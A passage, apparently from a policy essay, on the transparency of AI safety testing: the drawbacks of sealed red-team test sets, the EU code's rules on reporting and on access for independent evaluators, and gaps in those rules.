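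Keeping a test secret also makes its flaws harder to find. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read one set of supposedly harmful requests, they could point out that it included a question about dating apps. If a test is sealed, a second auditor should check the requests and the judge's decisions, and the first auditor should publish old attacks once they no longer work on current models.

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a signatory's full report, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove, while the public gets a summary at most. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them measure what the safeguards contribute. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

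These provisions have gaps. A signatory can release a model without an outside evaluation if it justifies doing so under the code's conditions. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company, a condition that will be hard to meet if the company is the evaluator's main client. A customer who reads only the public summary has to trust the evaluators, so the summary should include their names, who paid them, and how long they spent trying to break the model.
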